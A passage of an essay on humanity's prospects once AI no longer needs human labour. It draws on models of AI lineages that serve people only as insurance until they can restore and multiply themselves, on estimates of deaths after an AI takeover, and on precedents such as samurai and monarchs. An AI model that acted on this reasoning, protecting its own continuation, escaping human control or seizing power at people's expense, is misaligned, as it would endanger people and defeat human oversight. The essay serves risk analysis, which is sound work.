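Each cycle also has a probability p of a shock, such as a software fault or a power failure, that hits every copy in a lineage at once. Shared failures are plausible because companies run many copies of the same system. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI had about 10,000 AI agents working on one mathematical problem at the same time.

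After a shock, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If people could always tell the two apart, s would be 1, and if they were guessing it would be 0.5. A lineage can also restore copies without people, and h is its capacity to do this divided by people's capacity. Natural selection then favours lineages in which the share of copies serving people is

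f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if the result is negative.

Serving people works like insurance. A lineage that never serves people grows fastest in normal times, but the first shock destroys it if only people can restore it and they judge perfectly which copies are helpful. The first term in the equation is the value of the insurance. The second accounts for people restoring unhelpful copies by mistake, and the third for the lineage restoring itself. Mistaken restoration and self-restoration both give a lineage some protection even if it doesn't serve people.

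The table shows the share of copies that serve people, assuming shocks occur in 5% of cycles and serving people uses 10% of a copy's resources.

| How often people judge correctly | AI can't restore itself | AI has a quarter of people's capacity | AI has half of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if AI can't restore itself at all, help for people survives only if they judge correctly more than 74% of the time. However well they judge, AI stops benefiting from helping them once its own capacity for restoration reaches p/((1 − p)c) of theirs, which is 53% here. In this model, more reliable AI has less reason to help people. If shocks struck in only 2% of cycles, people would have to be right more than 86% of the time, and the capacity threshold would fall to about 20%.

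AI can reach the second threshold by investing resources in its own backups. Lo and Zhao find that the change is abrupt. As soon as a lineage can restore more copies by putting resources into backups than by putting the same amount into people, selection favours putting everything into backups. AI can also reach the threshold by multiplying. People can restore only a limited number of copies, so if there are ten times as many, each can expect a tenth of the help. AI's own capacity to restore copies is then ten times as large relative to that help, even though its technology hasn't improved.

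### When the help is too little

Some help from AI may not be enough to keep people alive. In the model, the human population has a steady growth rate of its own, which helpful AI copies raise and unhelpful ones lower. Both effects grow stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If a helpful copy does twice as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, at least a third of copies must be helpful. Otherwise, the harm eventually outweighs the help and the population's own growth combined.

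In the table, when AI has a quarter of people's capacity, 26% of copies help people who judge perfectly. Selection still favours helping them, but fewer than a third of copies do. If AI can also outgrow people without their support, the human population falls towards zero.

The outcome can depend on luck. If a larger population can restore more AI, growth in human numbers encourages AI to help, which makes human numbers grow further. A decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories from one starting point, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one of the two histories they describe in detail, people flourished because five shocks in the first generation slowed AI's growth. In the other, which had a single shock, people declined.

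People are safest when AI can't restore itself at all. If unhelpful AI reduces the human population, fewer people are left to repair the AI, so each shock destroys more of it. This eases the pressure on people, and their numbers recover. Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero in this case, even if it gives people too little help for steady growth. But in their equations, as in the ecologists' competition equations, a population counts as surviving even when it is too small to be safe in practice.

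Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because most of the quantities are hard to estimate. Their model also treats careful judgement as an inherited trait. People who check which AI is helpful put in all the effort while everyone shares the benefit, so the careful people can die out. Real governments could avoid this by using taxes to pay inspectors.

### Could humanity retire?

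Pensioners are a more encouraging precedent than horses. Most pensioners no longer produce much, and younger people could overpower them, but hardly anyone kills them for their savings. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that humanity could retire in much the same way.

Hanson thinks an economy run by machines could double roughly every month, instead of every fifteen years, and that the value of shares, patents and land would grow about as fast. At that rate, £1,000 of these assets would become about £4 million in a year. People who owned none would gain nothing from this growth, and he warns that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

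Growth like this would let rich people support everyone else by giving away a small share of their wealth. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* imagines American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. That 1% would amount to $500,000 for every person on Earth once their wealth had doubled about sixteen times, which would take less than a year and a half at Hanson's rate. The calculation assumes that a dollar would still buy as much of what people need, so it would fail if machines made land and food much more expensive.

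Retirement depends on the machines respecting human property. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Hanson, who compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer the locals, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law. He thinks people would be reasonably safe if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

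Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the example of Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could change the law and take it, but everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. AI systems might worry about this even more than people do, because newer models keep making older ones obsolete. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes letting AIs own property so that they come to rely on the system that also protects people.

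Taking property by force is also difficult and risky. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues this in a comment on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. An AI that wanted to kill people for their resources would have to overcome their resistance and whatever laws and norms protected them, and other AIs might stop trusting it. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful outcome in which people live on their capital, as landowning aristocrats did before the Industrial Revolution.

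AIs' fear of losing their own property next protects people only if AIs see them as part of the same group. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Retiring Humans* objected that robots would find it easy to tell who was in their group. American settlers took land from Native Americans for generations while protecting one another's title deeds, and their own property system didn't collapse.

A retirement could also be short. Hanson expects many of the robots to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, running about a thousand times faster than people. In three calendar years, they would go through three thousand years of their own history, including any wars and revolutions. He thinks such instability is probably the main danger to retired humans, though he thinks retired emulations would help to prevent it. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*,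 he predicts that the emulations will leave most of the Earth to people "at least for a while", in an era that may last only a year or two.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Pensioners also have protections that a retired humanity might lack. They vote, some of the people who run the country are their children, and most workers expect to grow old. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people today largely because they need people to function.

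Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, and they have money mainly because they work. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Voting, strikes and boycotts give people some deliberate control over companies and governments, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work has done much to keep both serving people, without anyone noticing. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or free.

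People could lose the means to live even if every AI did what its owner asked. A company that kept human managers would lose business to one where AI made decisions faster, and the winners could use their money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people become richer but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a worse one, in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs.

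David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the early years might look very good for the average person. He expects the danger to come later, after the economy has doubled so often that land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living quietly on one acre might then look "criminally decadent" to a society that could use the same acre to run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that people would lose everything. He says they might go on collecting a small rent forever.

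Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a state doesn't need its people's work. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich and left much of the population poor. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund, which now pays for a good part of government spending. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so the rules for sharing wealth may matter more than whether the state needs workers. However, both countries still have human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.

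### Monarchs and samurai

European monarchies show that a ruling family can keep its palaces after it stops governing. About twenty European states had a monarch in 1914, and ten of them still do, including Spain, which had no king between 1931 and 1975. Most of those ten monarchies had given up political power by then or did so later. The rulers of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary kept much more power and lost their thrones in war and revolution.

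Surviving monarchs are fairly popular and cost very little. The British government's main grant to the monarchy was about £132 million in 2025–26, roughly a ten-thousandth of public spending. Duvenaud uses kings as a warning, because they once owned almost everything and now receive a tiny share of the wealth. They are an encouraging example for people who hope only to live comfortably without being useful, but there are few of them, and a public that is fond of one royal family might not want to support a million.

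Japan's samurai were a hereditary class that, with their families, numbered almost two million in the early 1870s, or about one in twenty people. They had been warriors, but the country had been mostly at peace for more than two centuries, and many had become officials or had little to do. They still received hereditary stipends, originally paid in rice.

A new central government took over these stipends in 1871, and they soon consumed about a third of its budget. In 1873 it began conscripting ordinary men into the army, so it no longer needed a warrior class. In 1876 it ended the stipends and gave the samurai government bonds instead. About 260,000 of them received bonds averaging 415 yen at 7% interest, which paid 29 yen a year, well below a labourer's wages. About 500 of the richest, mostly former lords, received bonds averaging some 60,000 yen at 5%, which paid 3,000 yen a year.

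Inflation then reduced what the interest could buy, and many samurai sold their bonds or lost the money in business. Tens of thousands joined a rebellion in 1877, and the government's conscripts defeated them. Most of the leaders who abolished the stipends were samurai themselves, so belonging to the same class as the rulers did not protect the rest.

The samurai kept their claim to income for generations after the work behind it had largely gone, which supports Hanson. But once the government had other soldiers and needed the money, it cancelled the claim within a few years, even though the claim had the force of law. This supports Kulveit and colleagues. Most samurai then survived by finding work as teachers, police officers, clerks and farmers, which people could not do if AI did all such work better and more cheaply.

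The cost of supporting each class may explain much of why monarchs and samurai fared differently. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and people consumed only what they do now, they would use less than a thousandth of its output. People would at first be expensive to support, as the samurai were, but growth would make them cheap to support, as monarchs are. On this reasoning, they would be in most danger before that growth, and again if land or energy ran short.

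Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy, who he says mostly missed out on industrial wealth despite their land and political connections. This understates how well they did in the first century of industrialization. Many great landowners earned large sums from coal under their fields and rents in growing cities, and they were still among the richest people in Britain around 1880. Owning something the new economy needed protected them well during that period, though cheap imported grain and heavier taxes hurt them later.

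### What would it cost to spare people?

AI might support people who had neither work nor property if doing so took almost none of its resources. In his essay, Yudkowsky replies to some optimists who argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligent AI wouldn't bother with the Earth. He imagines AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, a far larger version of the solar capture that could threaten plants. If the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy.

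Yudkowsky compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth to $77 out of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Trade wouldn't help either, unless people could use the sunlight to make something that AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies use only about 800 billion watts in total, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted people alive could therefore easily provide for them, but the size of the solar system wouldn't make an AI spare people if it didn't already want them alive.

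Readers replied that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for those in need would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. The outcome for people therefore depends on whether AI would care about them even slightly.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research thinks advanced AI would probably leave people the means to live. His *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that AIs with goals their developers didn't intend have already seized power. If these AIs cared nothing for people and nobody gave them a reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping people alive would delay this growth by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AIs would lose well under a billionth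 of the resources they could eventually reach.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight reason to make this sacrifice. They might have picked up some concern for people in training. Or they might expect a reward for sparing humanity from other civilizations that cared about people, which they could meet or bargain with at a distance. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, and that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths.

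AIs with a slight reason to keep people alive might still not do so. They could be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, they could be racing one another to expand, or they could never get round to something that mattered so little to them. They might also kill people to make the takeover succeed. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that there is a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

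Even these survivors might not keep the world they know. According to Greenblatt, AIs with only a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in shelters, since that would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Similarly, some animals that conservationists have saved now live only on a few guarded islands.

A billionth of an enormous amount is still a lot. If a short delay to spare people put whole galaxies out of reach, an AI might compare the Earth with those galaxies instead of with its total wealth. An AI willing to give up at most a thousand stars to save people would let them die if saving them meant giving up a million. Greenblatt's argument works only for an AI willing to spend a fixed fraction of its resources on people, however rich it becomes.

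His 85% is the least certain part of the calculation. One commenter on the essay, who accepted much of his reasoning, put the chance that AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. An AI that cared a little could also care about the wrong thing. If it liked the sight of happy people, it might prefer to make something simpler that only looked happy, much as farmers who wanted more meat bred chickens that can barely walk.

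Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, with little in between. He thinks people would notice and fight back, so AI could not let them die off gradually as a side effect of building factories. Greenblatt's middle cases depend partly on people being too weak to be worth killing, but people who still controlled armies, power stations or rival AIs would be more dangerous to leave alone.

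### People design the systems and make the laws

The best reason to doubt that earlier cases predict what will happen to humanity is that people decide how to train AI, what it may own and which jobs it may do. Horses could not influence how engineers built tractors, and conifers could not influence how flowering plants evolved. Hand-loom weavers could petition Parliament, but they didn't design the power loom and few of them could vote.

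Training could decide whether AI has the slight concern for people that Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that learning from human writing, or only partly successful efforts to teach AI good values, might be enough to produce it. The essay compares this concern with people's likely reluctance to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out. Developers can test for such concern before giving a system much power, but a test on a weak system may not show how a much stronger one would behave. Current methods also don't let developers choose an AI's values precisely.

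The law could give AI reasons to leave people alone even if it didn't care about them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. If people can switch an AI off or take what it earns at any time, it may do better by attacking first, and people may reason the same way about the AI. With enforceable rights, both sides could make many small trades, and starting a fight would lose them the gains from future trades.

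People can at least discuss terms with AI, which ants can't do with people. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that a colony of ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, and argues that the main reason people don't hire ants is that they can't communicate with them. But someone who could talk to ants would still hire them only until a robot could do the work for less. The peace Salib and Goldstein describe similarly depends on people continuing to have something that AI wants, and once their work is worth little, their property would be most of what they had to offer.

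Governments could give everyone some property before wages disappear. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil money. The dividend is very popular and its recipients can vote, yet the governor cut it roughly in half in 2016 after oil prices fell. A legal right to income is much better than none, but whoever controls the budget can reduce that income, as Japan's government did with the samurai's stipends.

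People could also deliberately keep AI dependent on them, for example by requiring human control of power stations and chip factories. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that this would offer some protection even if AI wasn't very helpful. But a country or company that let its AI run everything would save money and might gain a military advantage, so governments would have to agree on such a rule and check that others were following it. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic, thinks an international treaty could stop the development of superintelligent AI altogether.

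Good design at the start may not last either. Lo and Zhao consider what happens if people first ensure that AI is helpful and then lose control of which systems multiply. Suppose people no longer reward helping, each cycle leaves a helpful lineage 5% smaller than it would otherwise be, and there are fifty cycles in a human generation. After one generation, the ratio of helpful lineages to those that never help would fall to about 8% of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). This assumes that AI values change and compete much as genes do. An AI that wanted to stay helpful, and could check its successors carefully, might prevent this decline.

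Hanson writes that most attempts to influence the distant future fade like splashes in a river, but that laws, languages and constitutions can last a long time because so many people rely on them. A law that gives people a share of AI's income would need somebody able to enforce it decades later. Arranging this enforcement is easier while people still staff the courts, the police and the power stations.
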